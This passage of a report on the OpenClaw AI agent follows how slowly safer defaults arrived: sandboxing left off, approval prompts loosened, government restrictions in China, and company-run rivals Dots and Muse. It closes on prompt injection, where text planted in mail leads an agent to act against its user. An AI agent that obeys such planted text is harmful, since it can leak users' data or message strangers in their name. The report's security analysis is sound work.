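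In November the project was still issuing patches every few days. TechSpot's download page lists versions 2026.11.5 and 2026.11.8, and 86 people contributed to the second.

### From warning to safer default

The time between a warning and a safer default setting varied greatly. OpenClaw began to require a password or token for the gateway within days of O'Reilly's January findings. According to Fort, the change from open access to pairing also came in January. Neither change took much away from an owner who used the agent alone.

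The sandbox limits what the agent can do for every user, and the delay in turning it on by default had no clear end. On 8 September, six months after the Krebs on Security article, OpenClaw's *Configuration* still listed "off" as the default. In April, the project had also loosened its approval prompts, letting commands run on the host without asking. It later added an automatic mode that approves low-risk commands and refers others to a person, but owners have to turn it on.

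Steinberger's complaint about *Agents of Chaos* shows how far the defaults had lagged. He objected that Shapira and colleagues had tested OpenClaw with disabled guardrails, broad command-line access and no sandbox, as if users got this setup when they installed it. He had a point about the guardrails, but a new user did get an agent without a sandbox and, by the time he wrote, without approval prompts.

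### From warning to binding rule

China provides the clearest dates for government action. About five weeks after the industry ministry's first warning, orders restricted OpenClaw in some state bodies and banks. After ten months, there was still no binding rule for people who installed the agent themselves. These dates show how long officials took to issue orders but not whether anyone obeyed them, and the timing may have differed in other countries.

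### Dots and Muse

Large companies have since begun to offer similar agents to people who would never install OpenClaw. OpenAI introduced Dots in September and opened it on 2 December to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and it can start work unprompted. Its main competitor is Meta's Muse. In October, the broadcaster CNA reported that Mark Zuckerberg had said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. That is far more than the number of OpenClaw installations counted in any scan. Setting up an account takes more commitment than starring a project, but it does not show regular use.

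A company that controls an agent's software can shorten some of the delays that OpenClaw's users faced. If the agent runs on the company's servers, the company can fix a flaw for everyone without waiting for millions of owners to update. It can also require approval before a purchase, and it does not have to rely on beginners to configure a sandbox. Regulators also have a company to hold responsible. Microsoft's Scout, an agent for businesses built on OpenClaw's technology, works under its own identity rather than an employee's, according to the foundation.

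Planted text can still do harm despite these controls. An agent that reads a user's mail and can also write to strangers still has the lethal trifecta, whoever runs it. With central control, one bad default also reaches every customer. If planted text succeeded against one account in 10,000 over a year, a service with 10 million users would have 1,000 victims.
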